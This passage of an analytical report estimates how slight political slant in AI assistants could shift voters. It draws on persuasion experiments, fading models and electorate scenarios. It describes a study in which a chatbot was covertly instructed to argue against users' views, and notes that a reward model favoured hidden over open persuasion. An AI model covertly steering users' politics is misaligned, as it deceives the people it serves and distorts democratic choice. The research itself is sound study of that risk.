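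Warnings also reduce the influence of accurate answers. ChatGPT was correcting beliefs that most economists consider mistaken, and participants who distrusted it kept more of those beliefs. If politicians persuade their supporters that an assistant is biased, both its real slant and its useful information will probably influence those supporters less.

### From a strong slant to a slight one

To estimate the effect of a slight slant from trials of strong ones, an analyst has to assume how the effect shrinks with the slant. Let S be the slant in the trial and s the slant of an ordinary assistant. One simple rule is

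effect at s = effect at S × (s/S)^k

If k is 1, the effect is proportional to the slant, so an assistant with a tenth of the slant has a tenth of the effect. That assistant has more than a tenth of the effect if k is below 1, and less if k is above 1.

Lin and colleagues' election experiments are a useful starting point because they measure vote choice and isolate slant reasonably well. Both groups talked to a model about the same election, and only the side the model took differed. If the two slants are equally strong, half the gap between the groups estimates the effect of a slanted model compared with a neutral one. The table shows this half-gap averaged over the two candidates in each country. The remaining columns assume that an assistant rated 0.3 on the scale from −3 to +3 has a tenth of the slant of an open advocate, which would score 3.

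| Election | Strong slant | Slight slant, k = 0.5 | Slight slant, k = 1 | Slight slant, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 1.3 points | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Canada, 2025 | 4.6 points | 1.4 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Poland, 2025 | 3.9 points | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The choice of k changes the estimate about thirtyfold, far more than the choice of election does.

Some evidence suggests that k is below 1. In Epstein's simulation of a voice assistant, the shift on the voting scale fell slightly less than the imbalance of the answers did, which implies a k of about 0.84 with four answers and 0.68 with six. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest diminishing returns. Their most persuasive combination of methods produced four times as many factual claims as the average set-up (22.5 against 5.6) but moved opinion only 1.7 times as far (15.9 points against 9.4). An obvious slant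 may also provoke resistance that a slight one does not, as the warning experiment suggests.

There is also a good argument for a value above 1. An advocate leaves out the other side's case, whereas a slightly slanted answer usually includes it. Readers of either minimum-wage answer at the start learn that wages rise for many workers and that some employers cut hours. If opinions respond to the facts people learn, the two answers should have almost the same effect. Order mattered greatly in the search experiments because most people never reached the later pages, but people can easily read a whole sentence. Epstein's simulation does not settle this, because even with the weaker slant, its answers were mostly one-sided.

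The form of the slant may therefore matter more than its rating. An assistant that presents only one side on one question in ten could get the same average rating as one that always presents both sides but emphasizes one slightly more. Proportional scaling is fairly safe for the first assistant, since one answer in ten has the full effect and the rest have none, but it is little more than a guess for the second. An analyst who has to choose a value could use k = 1 as the central estimate and also report results for 0.5 and 2.

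Scaling also assumes that everything else about the conversation stays the same. Lin and colleagues' models spent the whole conversation on the candidates, while a user might ask one question and get a short reply. Many of the strong trials, unlike Lin and colleagues', compare persuasion with a control group that had no political conversation, so part of their effect comes from information and would remain without any slant. Dividing the whole effect by ten shrinks that part too, so the result doesn't measure the effect of either information or slant.

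Potter and colleagues' experiment provides a rough check on the proportional estimate for the US election. It found a shift of about 2 points in vote share, roughly 15 times that estimate. Those older models may have been much more than a tenth as slanted on the two candidates as an advocate would be, and their answers may have contained persuasive information that was not slanted. Chance could also account for a good part of the gap, because the net change was 18 people. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the effect of default slant is negligible, but it cannot show which value of k is right.

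### When participants guess the purpose

People in an experiment may report the change of opinion they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The designs described here make this easy, because participants answer the same question before and after talking to a chatbot that argues for one side. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this could also have made some of them resist, so the bias need not always inflate the result.

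If a trial of strong slant overstates the effect, scaling its result down to estimate the effect of a slight slant leaves the percentage error unchanged. Suppose the trial finds a shift of 10 points, of which 3 come from participants giving the answers they think the researchers want. The real effect is 7 points, and if a slight slant has a tenth of that effect, it shifts opinion by 0.7 points. An analyst who scales down the measured 10 points gets 1.0, which is 43% too high.

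A direct trial of slight slant can tolerate less error of this kind. If the real effect is 0.7 points and participants' wish to be helpful adds half a point, the measured effect is 1.2 points, an overestimate of 71%. But participants can hardly please the researchers if they cannot tell which way the assistant leans. Using a neutral assistant as the control also helps, because both groups then have the same kind of conversation and any general urge to report a change cancels out. Fisher and colleagues used such a control. In DeliberationBench, the control group talked about travel, so only the other participants had reason to think that the researchers wanted their views to change.

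Demand effects are unlikely to explain all of the persuasion in these trials. More than half of the effect in Chen and colleagues' first experiment remained after five weeks, when participants would have had to remember what answer to give. In the petition experiments, signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. That is a lot to do just to please a researcher, although these participants too were in a paid study.

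Paid participants also give the assistant more attention than most users would. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper noted that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot in a survey may be unusually open to new arguments. The setting can matter a lot. In the eight-week field experiment, the single open conversation moved attitudes about five times as far as the hidden persuasion moved the people it reached.

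## How effects fade or build up over months of use

Most trials of persuasion by AI assistants measure opinion within minutes of a single conversation. Someone who uses an assistant for months will have partly forgotten one political answer before reading the next, so the effect of a slant on them depends on how much each answer still influences them when they read later ones.

### A simple model

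Suppose each exposure moves a person's opinion by e, the person has k exposures a week, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. Then

effect this week = r × effect last week + k × e

The effect grows until the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, and it then settles at

settled effect = k × e / (1 − r)

Chen and colleagues found that 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If the same fraction, r, survives each week, then r is the fifth root of 0.57, or about 0.89. With continued use, the effect then levels off at about nine times the effect of one week's exposure.

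Let e be 0.01 SD, close to the proportional estimate for a slight slant in the Canadian election. Let k be 0.3, or about one political answer every three weeks. That makes 2.4 answers over eight weeks, a little below the earlier estimate of 3.0 broadly political conversations per adult. The effect settles at about 0.028 SD, enough to move opinion on an evenly split yes-or-no question by 1.1 percentage points among people with that much exposure. It reaches 60% of this level in eight weeks and 90% in about 20.

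The formula assumes that old effects fade at the same rate as new ones, that the effect of a slight slant fades like that of an open argument, and that every exposure pushes the same opinion in the same direction. Its most important assumption is that repeated exposures add up. If a later answer only refreshes an argument that the user has already accepted, the total can never exceed the effect of one fresh exposure, which in this example is 0.01 SD, about a third of what the formula gives.

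### How quickly effects fade

Other follow-ups suggest faster fading at first. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. That implies a weekly r of about 0.8, which would roughly halve the settled effect to 0.015 SD.

Over longer periods, the formula predicts too much fading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with its participants in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). With an r of 0.89, the formula predicts that only about 0.1 points would remain. Its separate experiment on charitable giving found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

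The effects of newspaper op-eds also fade quickly at first and then slowly. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading one moved policy attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), about half of the gap between readers and non-readers closed within ten days, but views changed little from then to day 30.

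A curve with a fast and a slow rate of fading fits these results better than one with a constant rate. For example, 60% of each effect might fade fast, with 30% of that part surviving each week, while the other 40% fades slowly, with 97.5% surviving each week. The accumulated effect for any such curve is k × e times the sum of the shares that survive after zero weeks, one week, two weeks and so on. The table uses the same k and e as before.

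| | Constant fading (r = 0.89) | Fast, then slow fading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one effect left after ten days | 85% | 49% |
| Share left after one month | 61% | 36% |
| Share left after ten months | under 1% | 13% |
| Accumulated effect after eight weeks | 0.017 SD | 0.011 SD |
| Accumulated effect after one year | 0.028 SD | 0.038 SD |
| Settled effect | 0.028 SD | 0.051 SD |

For an eight-week campaign, a constant rate of fading gives a larger estimate than the two-speed curve. For people who use an assistant for years, the part of the effect that fades slowly matters more, and the two-speed curve gives a settled effect nearly twice as large as the constant rate does. That long-run figure is very uncertain because it depends on how much of the effect remains after ten months, which could be from 3% to 26% given the interval around the 1.9 points.

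The same curves give the last term of the chain, the share of an effect that lasts until the vote. If exposures are spread evenly over the eight weeks before the vote, an average of 70% of the effect remains at the constant rate of decay and 47% on the two-speed curve. When voters show an assistant a photo of their ballot the night before they fill it in, nearly all of the effect remains. People use assistants more for politics as an election approaches, so the true average is probably higher than these figures.

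All of these follow-ups concern open arguments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla came closer to testing slant in a pilot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The pilot therefore compared a one-sided assistant with a neutral one, although the slant was strong.

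The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. This fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later, 0.06 to 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, which could be due to chance. These estimates are too noisy to show which curve is right. The most lasting change was in people's beliefs about the evidence. After eight weeks, users of the one-sided version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

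Changes in feelings towards the other party may fade faster than changes in policy opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who spent five minutes with a chatbot discussing how Republicans think about environmental policy felt warmer towards Republicans, but most of the gain disappeared within a week. When the researchers pooled their two follow-ups, they found a remaining gain of about 0.12 SD, concentrated among the more extreme partisans.

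### Whether repeated exposures add up

The most direct attempt to measure how effects build up comes from research on partisan news. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments and questioned people again after a week or more. In the first, each of 7,393 Americans read a short Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or a piece about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinions 0.14 SD in a conservative direction, and two weeks later the difference was 0.22 SD. Chance can easily explain the apparent growth. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

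In the other two experiments, participants said how many of nine technology companies the government should break up. People who watched an MSNBC clip chose 0.49 more companies than people who watched a cooking clip, and a week later they chose 0.23 more. The effect of a Fox clip fell from 0.31 fewer companies to 0.11 fewer. With articles instead of clips, the MSNBC effect did not shrink, while the Fox effect disappeared. Taken together, the four effects kept about half their size after a week, which is closer to the two-speed curve than to an r of 0.89. But only 38% of participants returned in one experiment and 54% in the other, so the share that remained of any single effect is mostly noise.

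To test whether effects build up, the researchers assigned some people in the marijuana experiment an article in each of two consecutive weeks. They found no reliable sign that two articles from the same side persuaded people more than one did. The experiment was unlikely to detect such a difference, because its 1,194 participants were divided among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 in each. The 95% interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of one.

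Accumulation is hard to detect because researchers have to compare people who read two articles with people who read only the second. The groups differ only by the effect of the extra article, which is at best as large as the already small effect of a single article. Baum and colleagues calculate that even if a second article added as much as the first, an experiment would need 11,028 people with three groups, or 33,083 with all nine combinations. If it added half as much, the experiment would need about four times as many. They conclude that researchers with ordinary budgets cannot settle the question by experiment unless they make strong assumptions about how effects combine.

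Baum and colleagues think a second exposure most likely adds less than the first. They cite work by Matthew Levendusky in which two doses of like-minded news polarised people more than one dose did, but the second added less than the first. They also cite a study by Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese that suggests repetition may add nothing. Similarly, six answers from Epstein's simulated voice assistant had far less than six times the effect of one. But years of watching cable news seem to have moved votes by more than the small effects of single broadcasts would suggest.

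The one hint that an assistant's effect grows over time comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people judged news items with a chatbot's help over four weeks. The chatbot may have become more effective at correcting them during that time, but this finding is exploratory. It also concerns how readily people accepted each new correction, rather than whether a single opinion strengthened over time. Greater acceptance could reflect growing trust in the chatbot. Participants' accuracy without help declined over the same four weeks.

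### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion over months of fairly ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks with no attempt to persuade them, so that they would come to know and trust it. They could also import a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used.

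In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group (1,422 people) used the version that argued against each person's view on universal basic income. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or automation. The other two groups used an unmodified version. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

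The researchers chose basic income as a topic on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money.

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention of basic income. Not every mention amounted to persuasion, because the chatbot sometimes hedged, especially when it was assigned to argue against the policy. It argued its assigned side at least once with 44% of the hidden-persuasion group, and the whole group averaged 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks.

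Of the 3,160 participants, 2,566 completed the final survey. Positive numbers in the table are movements towards the side the chatbot argued for, and brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (17 to 25) |
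| Median words about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The final effect of 0.034 SD is statistically significant by the preregistered one-sided test, but the two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no upward trend, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. The effect could still have built up slowly, because each estimate had a margin of error of at least 0.03 SD, about as large as the final effect.

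### Why the effect was so small

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots persuade well once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Their rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap, because even among the people reached, the effect was 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

This estimate assumes that the hidden persuasion worked only through conversations where the chatbot clearly argued its side. If hedged mentions also had some effect, the effect per person reached would be even smaller, and the rarity of those conversations would explain even less.

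Fading probably explains another part of the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and the effect of the hidden persuasion up to eight weeks later. Among those reached, the effect was 0.14 SD for participants who had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. It was 0.087 SD for participants who had one within seven days of the survey, which is close to the figure for everyone.

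The difference between 0.034 and 0.36 SD breaks down roughly into three factors. The first, a factor of 2 from 0.034 to 0.068 SD, reflects how many people the persuasion reached. The second, another factor of 2 from 0.068 to 0.14 SD, may reflect fading. The third, a factor of about 2.6 from 0.14 to 0.36 SD, is the difference between a brief mention and a sustained argument. The researchers explain the weak effect among those reached in the same way: a remark about basic income in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a long discussion full of facts. The open conversation contained four times as much text on the subject, which supports their explanation.

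The breakdown is approximate. People who talk to a chatbot about the economy just before a survey may differ from those who do not, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. Part of the last factor could also be a demand effect, since people in the open conversation were more likely to think it was meant to persuade them. Their ratings on this question were 1.55 SD higher than those of the control group, which chatted about autumn.

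The data are compatible both with full accumulation, in which each persuasive conversation adds the same amount, and with no accumulation. The third of participants with the most predicted openings for persuasion moved no further than the third with the fewest, but full accumulation would have produced only a small difference between them. The average effect of 0.034 SD would imply about 0.028 SD per persuasive conversation, so the top third, who averaged 1.87 such conversations, would have moved by about 0.053 SD, and the bottom third, who averaged 0.78, by about 0.022 SD. If predicted openings roughly followed a bell curve, that difference would equal a slope of about 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The measured slope was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.038, which includes both 0.014 and zero.

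A better test is to compare the simple model's prediction with the measured effect. Suppose a mention of 54 words has 54/212 of the effect of the open conversation, or 0.092 SD. With 1.2 persuasive conversations spread evenly over eight weeks and an r of 0.89, the simple model predicts a final effect of 0.077 SD. That is more than twice the measured effect and slightly above the top of its interval. The two-speed curve predicts 0.052 SD, which lies inside the interval. Both predictions should be somewhat higher, because the chatbot reached many people only in the last three weeks, which left little time for effects to fade. Analysts should therefore treat the simple formula's result as closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, at least over weeks.

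### How users reacted

Some users noticed the hidden persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing both to recommend it to a friend and to keep using it. The researchers argue that a company that tried this would risk losing customers, which would limit the number of exposures and the time they had to build up.

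Participants' behavior supports this argument less than their stated views do. The group sent about as many messages as the others (four fewer per person, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more) and trusted the chatbot as much. But the researchers paid participants $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, so few had reason to leave. We don't know whether a drop of a tenth of an SD in stated willingness would make people switch assistants in real life. An assistant might also lose fewer users over a slant it has always had than over a sudden change, because users would have no earlier version to compare it with.

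### From one issue to a general slant

The experiment probably had a larger effect than a similar effort would have elsewhere. Velez and colleagues expect less movement on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. Payment and the topics added to the home page also gave the chatbot openings to bring up basic income that it would not have in ordinary use. Even so, it did so in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

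Other features probably made the effect smaller. The researchers kept the chatbot restrained to avoid suspicion, and they changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, whereas many people have used their assistant for years. The consent form also stated that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but they cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. The experiment therefore does not show how long the effects of the hidden persuasion or the open conversation would have lasted.

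Even a perfect measurement of this effect would not estimate the effect of a default slant, because the chatbot had instructions to argue about one issue and had to wait for a chance to bring it up. A default slant can affect any political answer a user asks for. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. If 5.75% of those conversations touched on politics, as in Anthropic's US data, a general slant could have appeared in nearly four per participant, compared with 1.2 persuasive conversations about basic income. The slanted answers would also be central to the conversation rather than passing remarks.

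On the other hand, each answer would lean only slightly, and the answers would cover many subjects. Someone who asks once about rent control, once about tariffs and once about policing has three exposures to the slant but only one on each issue. The formula's k would then be 0.3 a week for the slant as a whole and much less for any single opinion. The exposures would add up only if each answer also shifted something the issues have in common, such as a general leaning towards one party. Fox News seems to have had this kind of effect, since it moved votes in Senate races it hardly covered, but no experiment has tested whether a slightly slanted assistant does too.

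The chatbot moved supporters of a basic income against it and opponents towards it, so its effects would partly cancel across the whole population. A default slant instead pushes everyone the same way, including people who already agree with it and have little room to move. The average effect on people whom a chatbot always contradicted may therefore be too high an estimate for an assistant that tells half of its users what they already think.

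## Adding up to a whole electorate

The three cases below apply the chain of estimates to an imaginary election with two candidates and 100 million voters. They illustrate the method and are not forecasts. The change in support in each case is measured as what remains on election day, so it already accounts for repeated exposure and fading.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters exposed | 8% | 25% | 40% |
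| Change in support among exposed voters | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 3 points |
| Change in support across the electorate | 0.008 points | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Votes that switch | 8,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Change in the margin, in votes | 16,000 | 200,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Change in the margin, in points | 0.016 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The last two rows assume that every vote one candidate gains comes from the other.

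### Where the inputs come from

The 8% is Van Green's figure for adults using chatbots for election information in October 2026, and the 40% is the highest survey estimate for AI in general. The middle figure is a judgement. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* cites a survey in which about one in five Americans were already asking ChatGPT about politics, and users of other assistants would add to that. Exposure could exceed 40% if it included political AI summaries in search results, which Eddy's survey did not count separately.

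The eight-week field experiment supports the lower end. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform were about the midterms. Participants had about 65 conversations each, so there was roughly one election conversation for every two people over the eight weeks, even though the researchers were paying them to use the chatbot.

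The low effect of 0.1 points is based on the proportional estimate for a slight slant in the US presidential election, which was 0.13 points for one conversation. If 70% of that effect lasts until the vote, 0.09 points remain. Four such conversations would leave 0.36 points, close to the middle case, if their effects added up in full. A single conversation could also have an effect of about 0.4 points if voters were as easy to persuade as those in the Canadian and Polish experiments and little of the effect faded.

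The high effect of 3 points is much harder to justify. Openly partisan chatbots achieved about that much on average in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments, so a slight slant would have to work as well as open advocacy, or many small effects would have to add up with almost no fading. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that openly partisan chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more in many cases.

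The nationwide Fox News effect in 2000, 0.15 to 0.2 points, is a rough check on the totals. The middle case is between half and two thirds of that, which seems possible for a weaker slant in a widely used product. The high case is six to eight times the Fox estimate and would need strong evidence before anyone relied on it.

### Which input drives the range

The high total is 150 times the low one. Exposure accounts for a factor of 5, and the effect on exposed voters accounts for a factor of 30. The total runs from 0.032 to 0.16 points if only exposure changes and the effect stays at 0.4 points, and from 0.025 to 0.75 points if only the effect changes and exposure stays at 25%.

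Most of the uncertainty about the effect comes from k, the exponent used to scale a strong slant down to a slight one. Changing k can change the estimate about thirtyfold. The choice between the American and Canadian experiments changes it by a factor of 3.5, and the choice between the two fading curves by a factor of 1.5. An experiment comparing a slightly slanted assistant with a neutral one would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another survey of who uses chatbots.

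The effect could be smaller than in the low case. With k = 2, one conversation with a slightly slanted assistant moves an American voter by only 0.013 points. At 8% exposure, that would switch about 1,000 votes out of 100 million.

### Replacing three cases with random draws

Three cases give a range but do not show which totals are likely. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from a range the analyst has chosen, multiplies the values and records the total. Repeating this many thousands of times shows how often each total occurs.

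The analyst also has to choose the shape of each range. When an input could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, analysts often use the lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It makes half the median as likely as twice the median. If the analyst is 90% sure that exposure lies between 8% and 40% and 90% sure that the effect lies between 0.1 and 3 points, the medians are about 18% and 0.55 points, and the median total is 0.10 points.

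If the two inputs are unrelated, 90% of the totals fall between 0.015 and 0.64 points. This range is narrower than the one from the low case to the high case because the inputs are rarely both extreme in the same direction. The average total is 0.19 points, nearly twice the median, because a few very large totals pull it up. The effect on exposed voters accounts for 82% of the variance in the logarithm of the total.

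However, the share of adults exposed and the effect per person are related. The estimate from Anthropic's logs is 0.3 election conversations per adult. That is about four each if 8% of adults had them all, but fewer than one each if 40% did. A simulation that draws the two inputs independently will sometimes combine 40% exposure with an effect that requires four conversations each, which is five times as many conversations as the logs support. The simulation should therefore tend to pair high exposure with a smaller effect per person.

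The two inputs can also rise together. In an election with many undecided voters, more people may ask for help, and those who ask may be easier to sway. The table shows how much the link between the inputs matters. It uses the same ranges and measures the link as the correlation between the logarithms of the two inputs.

| Correlation between exposure and effect | 90% of totals fall between | Average total |
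|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.022 and 0.43 points | 0.15 points |
| 0 | 0.015 and 0.64 points | 0.19 points |
| 0.5 | 0.011 and 0.90 points | 0.24 points |

Building the link into the calculation is better than guessing a correlation. The analyst can draw the total number of political conversations first, then the share of voters who had them, and divide to get conversations per exposed voter. The analyst then calculates the effect from that number and from separate draws for the effect of one conversation, the scaling exponent and the rate of fading. The result is only as good as the ranges, and even a hundred thousand draws cannot make up for a guessed range for k.

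### Comparison with close elections

Several contests in 2026 were close enough for shifts of this size to matter. Higham (2026), in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*, reports that Colom, a Democrat, won Mississippi's Senate seat by 5,611 votes. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, which uses unofficial counts, shows the Democrat winning Iowa's election for attorney general by 23,692 votes. The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority* shows the Democrat leading by 322 votes in Minnesota's 1st congressional district. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, puts that lead at 324 and reports that a recount began on November 30.

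These results already include any effect of the assistants' slant. The slant changed the outcome only if the leader would have lost with neutral assistants, which is possible only if the slant favoured that candidate. For scale, the table also includes Florida's presidential vote in 2000, long before AI assistants.

| Contest | Leader | Margin | Shift in vote share needed | Smallest case that is large enough |
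|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa attorney general, 2026 | Democrat | 1.77 points | 0.88 points | High |
| Mississippi Senate, 2026 | Democrat | 0.58 points | 0.29 points | High |
| Minnesota's 1st district, 2026 | Democrat | 0.10 points | 0.05 points | Middle |
| Florida, president, 2000 | Republican | 0.009 points | 0.0045 points | Low |

A Republican won Louisiana's 2026 Senate race by 1.76 points, so a slant towards the Democrats could not have decided it. If the assistants had been neutral, the margin would have been wider.

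Most elections have much wider margins than these. Suppose the margins in a set of contests follow a bell curve centred on a tie, with an SD of 10 points. A slant that changes the margin by 0.2 points, as in the middle case, reverses a result only if the candidate it favours would otherwise have lost by less than 0.2 points. That happens in about 0.8% of contests, compared with about 0.06% in the low case and 9% in the high case. So a slant of the middle size could easily change the result of some election somewhere, but its chance of changing any particular one is below 1%.

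Control of Congress did not depend on such a shift in 2026. According to Skinner, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, so they would have had to lose at least 42 of those to lose their majority.

Readers can also easily read too much into the word "decisive". Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reports that four members of New Hampshire's House of Representatives won by one vote. In such a race, a supporter's flat tyre or a counting error could have changed the result. Higham recalls New Hampshire's 1974 Senate race. The first count put the Republican ahead by 355 votes, a recount put the Democrat ahead by 10, and another put the Republican ahead by two. The state eventually held a new election, which the Democrat won by 27,000 votes.

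Unlike a slant, flat tyres and counting errors help each party about equally often, so their effects roughly cancel over many elections. If a slant reverses one contest in 125, every reversal helps the same party.

### What the sum leaves out

Companies, campaigns and other voters may all react to a slant, and some people encounter it without using an assistant. The chain leaves out these effects because it treats each voter as encountering one slant in isolation while everyone else behaves as before.

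**Rival assistants.** Assistants with opposite slants would reduce the total shift, but in the 2025 ratings that Free Systems describes, nearly all the major models leaned left. A small rival could offset a large one only if its slant were much stronger. Suppose 44% of adults use an assistant with a slant of −0.3 on a scale from −3 to +3, and 6% use one that leans the other way. If both groups ask equally often and influence is proportional to slant, the smaller assistant would need a slant of +2.2, close to open advocacy, to cancel the larger one.

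AI assistants may come to differ more in their politics, as social media platforms did when Bluesky attracted the left and X moved right. If users then chose assistants by party, the average shift in opinion would shrink and each side would hear more of what it already believed.

Competition could instead push all assistants towards the centre. Free Systems cites work by economists showing that almost 90% of US urban dailies that covered politics openly advertised a party connection in 1870. Neutral reporting became a selling point in the following century. Assistants may face similar pressure, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much better than slanted ones.

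Users who dislike a slant can switch to another assistant, which reduces exposure. Those who leave probably disagree with the slant, so the remaining users' opinions have less room to move. Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. They also replayed 437 opening messages with instructions for open persuasion and scored the replies with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies users will prefer. The replies with hidden persuasion scored 0.41 SD higher than the openly persuasive ones, so a company that wants to please its users has a reason to avoid obvious advocacy. That incentive gives less protection against a slight slant that users do not notice, though outside auditors have more chances to find a slant that runs through answers on many topics.

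A party that knows an assistant leans against it can spend more on persuasion, which would push the total shift back towards zero. Chen and colleagues estimate that traditional campaign methods cost about $100 per persuaded voter, while chatbots cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to use them. At $100 per vote, winning back the switched votes would cost $0.8 million in the low case, $10 million in the middle case and $120 million in the high case. Campaigns could afford the first two. The New York Times, cited by Kotran, found that campaigns had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements alone by mid-October 2026.

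Changing votes probably costs more than this, because Chen and colleagues measured persuasion on policy questions among people who had agreed to watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot. The party also has to know about the slant before it can respond.

**Campaigns that influence the answers.** Campaigns' attempts to shape what assistants tell voters could add to a default slant or offset it, depending on which side does it better. Velez and colleagues think steering chatbots with biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* predicts that political advisers will put more effort into influencing chatbots' answers. It cites a survey from one country in which more than 75% of respondents saw information from AI as neutral, and nearly one in five said they had changed their opinion on an issue or politician after using a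 chatbot. The 75% figure is more useful than the self-reported changes of opinion, because people who assume an answer is neutral will not correct for its slant.

AI-written text also reaches people who never open a chatbot, through articles, posts and leaflets drafted with assistants and through AI summaries in search results. If the text keeps the assistant's slant, it adds to the total shift in the same direction. Suppose another half of the electorate reads such text and moves a tenth as much as exposed voters do in the middle case. That adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 points, a fifth of the original estimate.

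No study has measured how far a slight slant in AI assistants shifts opinion across a whole electorate. Campaign advertisements made with AI are not evidence of this effect, because the campaign chooses which side they take. Kotran quotes a Harvard report that, by late October, had found no standout cases of deepfakes misleading a group of voters. That is reassuring about deepfakes but is little evidence about slant, since a mildly one-sided paragraph would not make the news.

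**Conversation between voters.** Voters pass on what they learn, which probably increases the effect. If each voter who shifts moves one other voter a fifth as far, and so on down the chain, the total is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the direct effect. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than existing persuasion techniques do, but acknowledges that data are hard to get. Friends can also weaken the effect if they follow politics and disagree with the assistant. Whether conversation strengthens or weakens the effect overall may depend on the contest, since friends may correct a claim about a presidential candidate more often than one about a judge.

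**Low-profile contests.** The cases above use a single average, but effects are likely to be larger where voters know little about the candidates. In a contest with 5,000 voters, the middle case switches five votes and changes the margin by ten, enough to reverse a one-vote win. But the direction is less predictable than in a national race. An assistant that leans left on immigration may not consistently favor either of two school board candidates, and its answer may depend on which one has a better website. Such errors would change individual results without helping one party overall.

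### Whether small effects matter

David Rand says in 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* that the public worries a lot about AI and elections, while political scientists tend to think that opinions are very hard to change. The dispute over slight slant follows similar lines.

The concern is that if a few companies' assistants lean the same way, nothing cancels the slant. Free Systems does not predict this, but warns that without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives will in effect choose their models' political direction. It adds that people treat AI as an adviser, which may make them more open to its political cues. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that assistants could have a large effect without being unusually persuasive if people spend many hours with them, because persuaders have always struggled to get enough personal contact with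 the people they want to influence.

The opposing case is that assistants will rarely get the chance to persuade people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon also presents even the large experimental effects as modest, comparing a shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale to going from mildly opposing beer to feeling lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

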